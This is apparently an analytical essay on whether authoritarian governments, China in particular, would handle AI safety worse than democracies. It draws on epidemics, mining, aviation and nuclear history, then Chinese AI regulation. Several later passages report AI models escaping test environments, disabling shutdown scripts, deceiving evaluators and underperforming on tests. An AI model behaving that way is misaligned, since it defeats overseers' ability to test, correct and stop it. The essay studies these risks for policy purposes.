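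### Covid-19 and a possible AI incident

China had already learned once from hiding an epidemic. In 2003, officials concealed cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, until a military doctor exposed the cover-up. The government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, then built an electronic system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national authorities.

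When a new disease appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials discouraged hospitals from using that system freely. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private message. In early January 2020 the national health commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let a colleague publish the virus's genetic sequence anyway on 11 January. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification".

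On 14 January the health minister told provincial officials privately that the situation was grave. The public did not hear that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan. Researchers led by Shengjie Lai estimated that acting one week earlier would have reduced cases in China by 66% by the end of February, and acting three weeks earlier by 95%. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions, but the epidemic was doubling every few days, so the delay must have caused many more infections.

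Officials outside Wuhan also kept quiet. The city's mayor said on television that he needed authorisation to release information, so the problem lay partly in Beijing's rules, and honest local officials could not have solved it alone. In the United States, Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked to play the virus down. American scientists could contradict him in public, though this did not ensure a good response.

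Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, uses Covid-19 to predict how China would handle a serious AI incident. According to the summary of a 2026 episode of the Trivium China Podcast, such an incident could change Beijing's view of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Beijing would then "shut the door rather than share what happened". Schaefer predicts this secrecy even though she thinks China takes AI risk seriously.

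Ending open releases could be a precaution, since fewer dangerous models would become public. But it would come too late for models that people had already downloaded. According to the same summary, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, are based on Chinese ones. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that one of its models behaved dangerously and told only the government, users abroad would keep running it.

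Covid-19 is only one case, and AI accidents could be easier to investigate from abroad. Foreign researchers can test an open-weight model themselves, whereas they could not examine patients in Wuhan. But they cannot test a model that a laboratory uses only internally, and an accident with such a model might leave no evidence outside the laboratory.

### China's coal mines

Secrecy does not always prevent learning from accidents, since Chinese coal mines have become much safer since the 1990s. According to Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output*, an average of 7,619 people a year died in them between 1996 and 2000. In 2014 the official total was 931, although output had nearly tripled. Deaths per million tonnes of coal fell from between 5 and 6 to about 0.24. Chinese mines were still far more dangerous than American ones, which had fewer than 0.02 deaths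 per million tonnes.

Some of the reported fall in China's coal mine deaths may be false. Green notes in *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low* that people still doubt the counts and suspect cover-ups. But at the death rate of the late 1990s, the mines would have killed more than 20,000 people in 2014. If safety had not improved at all, companies would have had to hide over 95% of those deaths, which is very hard to believe.

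Several changes made the improvement possible. In 2001 the central government put workplace safety under a separate administration, so that safety officials no longer worked for the ministries responsible for production. The government also closed thousands of small mines, including more than 9,000 between 2006 and about 2012, according to Mining Monthly's *Chinese mines safer but deaths still mounting*. Larger mines could afford better ventilation and machinery that kept people away from the coal face.

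The government also changed officials' incentives on safety. In 2004 it began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year. Some provinces then adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which denied promotion to officials who missed their targets. *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, describes the programme as a response to years of worsening accidents.

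Officials also have a reason to lie when missing a target can end their careers. Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the ceilings and found that reported deaths often stopped just below the limit, which suggests that officials adjusted some of the figures. But deaths also fell faster in provinces with the promotion rules, so officials seem to have saved lives as well as falsified some reports.

The central government also made mines safer by giving local officials less discretion. Jia and Nie (2017) studied periods when the government moved oversight of mines to lower levels and back. Death rates were higher under local oversight, especially when the regulator was a local man, who would have found it easier to collude with mine owners.

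#### The Liushenyu explosion

On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed at least 82 people in China's worst mining accident since 2009. Four months earlier, Shanxi's mine-safety bureau had announced that coal-mine deaths in the province were 71.4% lower in 2025 than in 2021, according to GMT8 Press' *During the "14th Five-Year Plan" period, Shanxi's coal production increased* (2026).

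The mine kept one set of plans for inspectors and another for its real operations. According to Head Topics' *Deadliest coal mine accident in China in over 15 years kills 82* (2026), workers hid illegal tunnels behind fake doors made of wire mesh and plastic sacks, sprayed with mortar to look like rock. When someone outside warned of an inspection, they shut the doors and smeared them with coal ash. The log showed 124 people underground, but there were 247. The others had no location trackers, so rescuers did not know where to look. The mine also avoided installing gas monitors that might have revealed the tunnels.

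Officials had known about some of this. They put the mine on a national list of those with "severe hazards" in 2024 (BBC, *Secret tunnels and unregistered workers*) and fined its operator in 2025 after finding concealed workings, but the operator carried on. *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the county's party chief had inspected the mine only a few months before the explosion.

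Beijing made the disaster public. State media described the fake doors in detail, and the authorities began investigating the party chief and later a senior mine-safety official. Safety checks elsewhere helped to reduce national coal output in June by 9.7% from a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026). The central government was willing to accept lower coal output for the sake of safety and to expose local officials who had failed. But it still depended on inspectors whom a mine owner could fool with a painted door, or perhaps bribe.

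### Political connections and workplace deaths

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, measured how many more workers die because of such local protection. They studied Chinese companies listed on the stock market between 2008 and 2013, and called a company connected if any of its top executives had previously held a high government post. An NBER summary, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, gives annual rates of 0.084 deaths per 1,000 employees at connected companies and 0.024 at the others. At these rates, a company with 10,000 workers could expect about eight deaths in ten years if it was connected and two or three if it was not.

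After adjusting for other differences, Fisman and Wang estimate that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at other companies. Death rates were also higher within the same company when it had connected executives than when it didn't. This makes it less likely that the difference arose only because former officials work for companies in dangerous industries.

The likely reason is that inspectors left connected companies alone. The researchers found no public report of a major safety audit at any of them, while the rate at similar unconnected companies was just under 5%. After a fatal accident, this protection disappeared. Reported violations rose to the same rate as at other companies, share prices fell by up to 9% relative to unconnected companies, and the connected executives often left.

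In provinces with "no safety, no promotion" rules, the gap in death rates was smaller. Fisman and Wang warn that neither connections nor these rules were assigned at random, so something else might explain part of the pattern. Their study compares companies within one country, so it cannot show that authoritarian governments have more collusion than democracies. It suggests how an AI company with friends in government might avoid a serious inspection until after its first disaster, and how a government could reduce that risk by making inspectors' careers depend on finding faults.

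### China's airlines

Chinese airlines have a better safety record than Chinese mines. In the early 1990s, the airlines were among the most dangerous in the world, and a series of crashes killed hundreds of people. But after a crash at Yichun killed 44 people in August 2010, no Chinese airline had another fatal crash until March 2022. By February 2022, they had flown more than 100 million hours since the Yichun crash. Few countries with so much air traffic did as well.

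Regulators achieved this partly by accepting foreign help. They worked with the American aviation authority and Boeing to train inspectors and pilots and improve their rules. Airlines bought most of their aircraft from Western manufacturers, whose designs had already passed American or European tests, and received the manufacturers' safety warnings. The journalist James Fallows describes this cooperation in his book *China Airborne* (2012).

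The regulators also slowed the industry's growth as a safety precaution. In 2007, when airlines were growing faster than they could train experienced crews, the government stopped approving new airlines for about three years. Airlines also had to analyse data from their aircraft's recorders, so they could detect a dangerous landing even if the pilot didn't report it.

Aviation is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. Crashes are hard to hide, officials and their families fly on the same aircraft as everyone else, and foreign airports can turn away unsafe airlines. Hundreds of countries and companies share a system for investigating accidents.

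Even so, China is still secretive about politically awkward crashes. On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern airliner dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people aboard. American officials who had seen the flight data told reporters that someone in the cockpit had probably crashed the plane deliberately. More than three years later the Chinese regulator had still not published a full report, and it reportedly refused a request for information, saying that disclosure might endanger national security and social stability. If a pilot's mental state caused the crash, other airlines could have learned from a full report.

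### Near-accidents the American military hid

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan examined how well the US military learned from its own dangerous incidents. He found many near-accidents with nuclear weapons that earlier histories had missed, including several during the Cuban missile crisis.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it set off the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

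Three days later a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a real satellite came into view, and the combination confused them. The warning centre learned that the report was false only when no explosion followed.

Sagan found that officers had reason to keep such events quiet, since a reported mistake could harm a career or a unit's reputation. Secrecy also kept people in one command from learning about errors in another. Official histories played down the incidents or left them out. When investigators did examine an accident, they often treated the lack of a catastrophe as proof that the safeguards worked. They also often blamed the equipment's operators, as the Soviet experts did after Chernobyl.

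Investigators also missed dangers that did not fit their idea of an accident. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland. The bomber was watching the base so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact meant an attack. If it had crashed into the base and a bomb had exploded, the accident could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, the official inquiries did not discuss this possibility.

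A warning can therefore be lost in a democracy the same way it was in the chemical plant, particularly in an organisation that handles secrets and punishes mistakes. An AI company that hides a failed test from its competitors may create the same problem. But in a democracy, Sagan could eventually read declassified records, interview officers and publish a book that embarrassed the air force. His work came about 30 years after the crisis, which is too late to help if the next accident happens within five years.

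### When an authoritarian state learns

An authoritarian state learns most easily when its leaders can see the harm without relying on the people who caused it. Frightened subordinates cannot hide a crashed airliner or a radioactive cloud over Sweden. A fault that has not yet killed anyone, like the one at Ignalina, is much easier to ignore.

The leaders must also be able to admit the problem without damaging themselves. Beijing could blame mine owners and county officials for deaths in the mines, and punishing them made the central government look conscientious. Moscow could not explain the deaths in Sverdlovsk without revealing that it had broken a treaty. Whatever the leaders thought about safety, accidents in a secret military AI project would be more like the Sverdlovsk case than the mining deaths, because admitting them could reveal the project.

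Someone with the power to fix the fault must then gain from doing so. China's promotion rules gave provincial officials that incentive, while the Soviet nuclear regulator could not stand up to ministries that needed electricity. A strong central government can spread a solution quickly once it wants one, as China did when it closed thousands of mines.

But the mines improved only after tens of thousands of people had died in them, and the airlines only after a series of crashes. A government may not get that many chances with advanced AI, so it would have to learn from near-accidents, such as a model that is caught deceiving its testers. Only a few engineers may know about such a case, and their company and the local officials who support it may want to hide it. A leadership that wanted to hear about these cases would need inspectors who do not depend on the company or the province, and would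 have to protect the engineers who report them. Publishing the results of safety tests would also help other developers, in a democracy as much as in China.

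## Type of government or place in the race

Of the nuclear powers whose records outsiders can study, the Soviet Union treated its nuclear workers and the people living near its nuclear sites the worst. But it was also poor, had just fought a ruinous war on its own territory, and was behind the United States in the arms race. Each of these could explain part of its record even if authoritarian rule had no effect.

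### Rival explanations

The Soviet leadership wanted plutonium quickly because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. A democracy in the same position might have hurried too.

The war killed about 27 million Soviet people and destroyed much of the country's industry, and a famine followed in 1946 and 1947. Poverty could explain a shortage of good instruments, but it doesn't explain very well why Mayak's workers had no respirators until 1958, since masks cost very little compared with a plutonium plant.

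Safety standards were also weak everywhere. In the early 1950s, shoe shops in the United States and Britain X-rayed children's feet to check the fit. In the late 1950s, the international commission on radiation protection lowered its recommended limit for workers to an average of about 0.05 Sv a year. Soviet doses may have fallen after 1953 partly because scientists worldwide were learning more about radiation. But standards that were weak everywhere can't explain why doses were higher at Mayak than at Hanford, which opened four years earlier.

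The hardest problem is the small number of cases. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France have left enough records for a reasonable comparison, and of these only the Soviet Union was authoritarian. Even if type of government had no effect and each country was equally likely to have the worst safety record, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that the Soviet Union had it.

The cases also leave a gap:

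| | Ahead | Behind, or believed it was |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | United States after 1945 | United States in 1942–45, Britain, France |
| Authoritarian government | None | Soviet Union in the early Cold War, China |

No authoritarian government has ever had a comfortable lead in nuclear weapons, so nobody knows whether such a government would use a lead to be careful. The closest example of such a lead is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had no American competitor after 1969, but many people in the programme thought they were still racing.

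### Democracies that were behind

Britain and France were both behind the superpowers, and both took risks to catch up. Britain rushed its plutonium production at Windscale, and in 1958 it gave its air force a bomb called Violet Club before a safer design was ready. The bomb contained more than enough uranium for a chain reaction, so its makers filled the hollow core with tens of thousands of steel balls to stop a fire or a crash from setting it off. Ground crews had to drain the balls before take-off. At least once, the balls spilled onto a hangar floor and left the bomb without this protection.

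A democracy that is behind in an arms race can also be slow to admit harm, as France was with its nuclear tests. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960. In May 1962 an underground test there, code-named Béryl, blew radioactive gas and dust out of the mountain and over the spectators, who included two government ministers. France later moved its tests to Polynesia. In July 1974 fallout from one of them reached Tahiti, and officials did not warn the inhabitants. France did not pass a general law to compensate victims of its tests until 2010.

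Responses to the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests make it unusually easy to separate the effect of type of government from that of place in the race. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the ban. France and China refused, and both later tested their first hydrogen bombs in the open air. Each group included a democracy and a dictatorship, but the United States and the Soviet Union had finished most of their atmospheric testing, while France and China still had much to learn from such tests. Britain was behind the superpowers, but it could test underground at the American site in Nevada.

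Type of government may have affected when each country stopped testing in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, after protests and a case that Australia and New Zealand brought at the International Court of Justice. China continued until 1980. But France had also started earlier, so it may have stopped needing the tests sooner.

The British and French cases show that being behind can be enough to make a democracy take risks, but they don't show that a democracy in the Soviet Union's position would have done as much harm. Britain and France were richer, made far less plutonium, and were allied with the country that led the race.

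Britain traded safety for speed in the 1950s, although its alliance with the United States should have made it more careful, according to the race models. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to take such risks to catch up with the United States, because an American victory would not threaten it. But Britain was in a hurry because it feared the Soviet Union, wanted influence in Washington, and had to finish its hydrogen bomb before a test ban. A country can therefore rush without seeing the leading country as an enemy.

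### One party under three leaders

Comparing the Soviet Union at different times avoids many of the differences between countries. The same party ruled from the first Soviet plutonium reactor until 1990, while the country's leaders and its place in the race changed.

Under Stalin, whom Way and Weeks class as a personalist dictator, the Soviet Union was furthest behind in the race and exposed its workers to the highest radiation doses. Doses began to fall in 1953, the year he died. But by then the country had been building bombs for four years, and the plant's managers had five years of experience. The country also tested its first thermonuclear device that August. We can't tell from the timing which of these changes mattered.

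The dumping in the Techa river is more informative, because nearly all of it ended by November 1951, when Stalin was still in power and the Soviet Union was behind in the race. Mayak therefore didn't need a new leader or a better position in the race to reduce an obvious danger, though it did this by moving much of the waste to a lake.

The party could restrain Khrushchev, but his government still took large risks where it was behind. In October 1960 engineers at the Baikonur launch site were preparing the first flight of the R-16, a long-range missile meant to help the Soviet Union catch up. Moscow wanted a launch soon, and when the fuelled missile developed faults, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, let crews repair it without draining it first. He sat close to the pad while they worked. An engine ignited, and the explosion killed him and roughly a hundred others.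 The government announced that he had died in a plane crash and kept the truth secret until 1989.

By the time Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, the Soviet Union and the United States had roughly equal nuclear forces. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests for about 18 months, although the Americans continued theirs. This fits the idea that a country takes more precautions once it has caught up, though Gorbachev was also an unusual leader who wanted to spend less on weapons.

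Being behind in a race does not explain Chernobyl well. The warning about the control rods came in 1983 and the explosion in 1986. By then the Soviet Union was no longer behind in nuclear weapons, and the power ministry was not racing a foreign rival to build reactors. This is the best evidence that something other than the race made Soviet technology dangerous. It might have been authoritarian rule, but it might also have been central planning, under which ministries had to meet output targets and regulators were too weak to stop them. China today has authoritarian rule without most of the central planning, so Chernobyl may be a poor guide to its AI companies.

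### A democracy that believed it was behind

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many physicists in the United States feared that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, in the middle of the city. The team had planned to build it in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. Arthur Compton approved the new location without asking the university's president.

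The reactor had no radiation shield and no cooling system. Fermi relied on careful calculations, raised the power in small steps and kept it to about half a watt. Men stood above the reactor with a liquid that would stop the reaction if the control rods failed. The project also took some expensive precautions. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, put the full-size plutonium plant in remote Washington state partly because the first choice, in Tennessee, was too close to Knoxville.

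In late 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone followed him. Risky practices continued after the war, when the United States had no nuclear rival. Two Los Alamos physicists received fatal doses of radiation in separate accidents with the same plutonium core, one a few days after Japan's surrender and the other in May 1946. In the second, Louis Slotin was holding two parts of the experiment apart with a screwdriver, and it slipped.

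The wartime project shows that a democracy can take serious risks when it believes it is behind, and may keep taking them after it learns it is ahead. The project was secret, so it provides little evidence about how voters affect precautions.

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans again believed that they were behind. The air force feared that missiles would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it began keeping some of them in the air with hydrogen bombs on board. Bombers on these flights later crashed at Palomares and Thule. The United States was well ahead for most of this period, so a country that wrongly believes it is behind can take the same risks as one that really is.

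### Do countries that are slightly behind take the greatest risks?

CNAS argues that China is especially dangerous partly because of its place in the race. According to CNAS's 2024 report, countries that think they are slightly behind have historically accepted the greatest risks to catch up. The report makes this claim in one sentence, without giving an example.

The research closest to the claim is theoretical. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, a moderate gap can be more dangerous than a tie. They compare the follower to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but could still win by cutting a corner. Runners who are level have less reason to cheat, and runners who are very far behind give up.

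A simpler calculation, which is not from their paper, shows why. Suppose a shortcut raises a country's chance of winning by g and adds a chance d of disaster. It makes losing less likely by g + d. A loss costs e, the country's enmity, and a disaster costs 1, so the shortcut is worth taking if

e(g + d) > d, which means e > d/(g + d).

These are the results when d is 10%:

| Place in the race | Chance of winning with full precautions | Chance with the shortcut | Takes the shortcut if e is above |
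|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Slightly behind | 20% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Far behind | 0% | 2% | 0.83 |

The country that is slightly behind gambles most readily because the shortcut helps it most. But this result depends on invented chances of winning. If the shortcut also raised a tied country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, that country would gamble at the same level of enmity. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, countries that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a small gap is more dangerous than a tie.

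There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a repeated game in which unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps forward and safe development moved them 1 step. The planned test of whether the size of the risk affected players' choices found no significant effect. The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, and it just reached statistical significance in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor, and an unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90%. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas a country that skips safety precautions may harm everyone.

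History supports the claim that followers often hurry, which is weaker than CNAS's claim. Countries that were far behind or ahead took some of the worst risks. China was far behind both superpowers when it fired a live warhead over its own territory, and the United States was ahead when it carried out the Green Run and Castle Bravo. A proper test of CNAS's claim would need a list of technology races, an estimate of each country's position at the time, and a measure of the risks it took, including those that did no harm. Without such a test, the claim is a plausible hypothesis that applies to democratic followers as much as to China.

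### Too far behind to see the danger?

A follower may also take few precautions because it has not yet built anything it considers dangerous. In September 2026 Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggested that American developers might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel these risks too, according to *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* in The Standard. He also said that China had to balance developing AI with managing its risks.

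Xu may be right that engineers understand a danger better once they have seen it. Soviet plants replaced their dangerous vessels only after chain reactions killed people. But that is a poor reason to speed up AI development, because the capabilities that reveal a danger may also cause an accident. Chinese developers could instead study American incidents, and OpenAI had promised that same week to regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. Xu also has a commercial interest in faster development, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment.

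Chinese developers may be closer to the danger than he suggests. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that, according to an American security company, the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed test environment. A paper co-written by the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

Distrust may stop a follower from learning from the leader, because a competitor's warning is less convincing if the competitor would benefit when others heed it. Hall, Pan and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that Chinese researchers and state media criticised American calls to slow down, arguing that a slowdown could preserve American companies' lead.

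Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks Beijing has paid more attention to safety as China's models have improved. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, she writes that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern when China's models lagged. Leaders' speeches used to mention safety near the end, if at all. In this speech, Xi gave safety a prominent place and called for an early-warning system.

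If Lu is right, a China that catches up may become more careful, though a simple reading of the race models suggests the opposite. But she says the change may not lead to action and may be opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead AI governance has to address other countries' concerns. Xi's emphasis could also have grown because AI became more capable everywhere, regardless of China's place in the race.

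An earlier change in Chinese policy suggests that being behind in the race matters. The Carnegie Endowment describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, followed by a "Catch-Up Era" in which the government loosened its restrictions. The same party and leader were in power throughout. But the economy was weak, which may be another reason for the loosening. Many of the restrictions were meant to keep companies obedient, so loosening them did not necessarily make AI less safe.

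### What carries over to AI

The weapons record is most useful for understanding AI where the causes of danger are the same, such as the fear of losing a race and the wish to hide a mistake. Three differences between weapons and AI limit the comparison.

Private companies build most advanced AI, so a ruler who wants more precautions must make many companies comply, including some with powerful friends. A Soviet minister could order every plutonium plant to replace its vessels, but China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to the same Korea Times column, and their makers compete with one another as well as with Americans. China's coal mines are a better guide to this problem than its bomb programme. American companies compete with one another too, so a government's place in the race may explain less about precautions than it did in the 1950s.

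AI models are also much easier to copy than warheads. Rulers who distrusted their officers could lock nuclear weapons in a depot, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese systems can spread abroad in this way without any action by Beijing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that the leaders of Chinese AI laboratories said at the July conference that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that officials had held early talks about security risks with companies such as Alibaba, and that one option was to limit foreign access to the best models. No enforcement was planned.

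A follower can also copy some of the leader's work by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. CNAS (2026) accuses China of a campaign to extract American capabilities this way. Copying could shrink the leader's advantage and leave less time for precautions. The follower could also gain a capable model without the experience of building one, so its engineers might know less about how the model fails.

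The third difference gives rulers a stronger reason to be careful. Accidents at reactors and test sites rarely harmed the people in charge, though Nedelin and the French ministers at Béryl were exceptions. An AI system that escaped control could reach a ruler's communications, army and bank accounts wherever he lived. The record of the plutonium plants may therefore overstate how careless authoritarian governments would be with AI. Nuclear command is a closer comparison, because a mistaken launch could have killed the leaders too. The Soviet Union took some precautions in nuclear command that the United States did not.

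But a democratic leader would have the same reason to be careful, so that reason makes the two kinds of government more alike and does not by itself make the authoritarian one safer. It also applies only to accidents that a ruler expects to affect him.

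## What China and the United States have done about AI safety

The arguments about authoritarian caution lead to different predictions about China. If fear of losing power makes its rulers careful, they should talk a lot about control and hold AI systems back until officials have checked them. If they accept risk easily, new systems should reach the public quickly. If secrecy is the main problem, Chinese developers should publish few safety tests and outsiders rarely hear of accidents.

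More than one of these can be true, and some may fit the United States equally well. Anything both countries do is poor evidence about authoritarian rule.

### What China checks before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. American federal law has no such requirement. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) refers in its title to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Whether China's security assessment would stop a model like that depends on what officials test.

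China's safety tests for generative AI mostly check content. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, requires a company to have at least 2,000 test questions and sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those. It also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse at most 5% of those, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that won't discuss China at all. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy, but it doesn't list a model deceiving its testers or resisting shutdown.

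These thresholds make sense for offensive answers, where a few failures do limited harm. They would be far too loose for dangerous behaviour, because a model that disabled its own off switch in one of every 20 trials would pass a test that requires a 95% pass rate.

The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can train a model, test it and use it internally without any assessment, so if an AI system escaped during testing, it would do so before any assessment was required.

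Other Chinese institutions don't clearly fill the gap. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact). The China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly represented the country abroad when Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models independently.

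The gate therefore fits the prediction that fearful rulers want strict control, but most of it is political control of AI.

The Chinese government may test for dangerous behaviour in private. It also needs written rules less than the American government does, because it can pressure companies directly. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that Beijing forced the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots. The lack of a Chinese rule on dangerous capabilities is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it would be in a country where officials need a law to act.

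### Xi on loss of control

Xi spoke about AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, says this was the first known time he mentioned loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. At a Politburo study session in January, he had used the phrase about future technologies in general.

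Arcesati isn't sure what Xi meant in the speech. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. In an essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal, human control seemed to include people keeping their own judgement and power as AI spreads. But Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which might mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves.

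Chinese regulators had raised the risk of losing control of AI two years earlier. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a September 2024 safety framework that did not rule out a future AI gaining resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. A second version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

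TC260, a national standards committee that works under the guidance of China's internet regulator, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. The framework covers much of what Western safety researchers worry about. The risks it lists include models that take permissions or computing resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites reports of models disabling shutdown scripts, deliberately doing badly in tests, and breaking out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The preface warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

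Chinese regulators' concerns differ in part from those of Western safety researchers. The same framework calls innovation and development the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they could cut off the supply of chips. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* notes that the framework also covers threats to the state's ideological security. A later part of the framework proposes practical controls for AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its riskier actions, and its operator should cancel its credentials when it is retired.

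Following that plan would be a real safety precaution, but nobody has to follow it. According to SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do. These were the main Chinese measures by late 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and registration of public AI services, 2023 | Binding | Mostly content, data and users' rights |
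| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Detecting and blocking improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Many risks, including loss of control |
| National safety standard for AI agents | Binding once adopted; officials were still drafting it in September | Safety of agents |
| Export controls on advanced AI, October 2026 | Registration binding at once; bans and licences proposed | Transfers of technology abroad |

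The agent standard would give China a binding rule against loss of control if it required developers to show that they could stop an agent partway through a task. If it dealt mainly with identity checks and forbidden content, it would extend China's existing controls to a new product. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that it would be the first mandatory national standard of its kind in the world.

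Present evidence suggests that Chinese leaders know about the risk of losing control of AI and have told their regulators to prepare for it, which is more than sceptics expected a few years ago. The evidence shows much less about how much they would slow AI development for safety, because adopting a voluntary framework requires little sacrifice.

### Fast adoption with some exceptions

China's campaign to spread AI through the economy supports the prediction of fast deployment, but the government has also tried to limit the use of some systems. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can read its user's email, run commands and operate other software, became very popular in China in early 2026. In March, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing it on office computers. Around the same time, local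 governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies to companies that built on it.

The state therefore protected its own computers while local officials encouraged everyone else to take the risk. A ruler who cares mainly about dangers to himself would do roughly the same. But employers everywhere limit what staff can install at work, so this is weak evidence about how the type of government affects safety precautions.

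#### Open models

Open-weight models are a harder test, because Framework 3.0 warns that developers cannot repair every copy. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change as Chinese models closed the gap with the best American ones.

Later that month Xi renewed his support for open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks he did so because free Chinese models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology. She also expects stricter rules on releasing models and more testing of their capabilities beforehand. China is therefore accepting a risk it has identified, apparently to gain influence and market share.

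On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that could change this. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI with powerful hacking abilities, including a high success rate at escaping sandboxes (closed test environments) or at copying itself. Companies would need a licence to export the most advanced models, defined as those that have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, or rank in the top ten on a leaderboard.

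The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson gave keeping AI under human control as one reason for the draft export rules. China may have other reasons, since in recent years its list of controlled exports has mostly given it leverage over countries that depend on its technology, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministries also proposed automatic licences for some open-source exports and left out technology already in the public domain.

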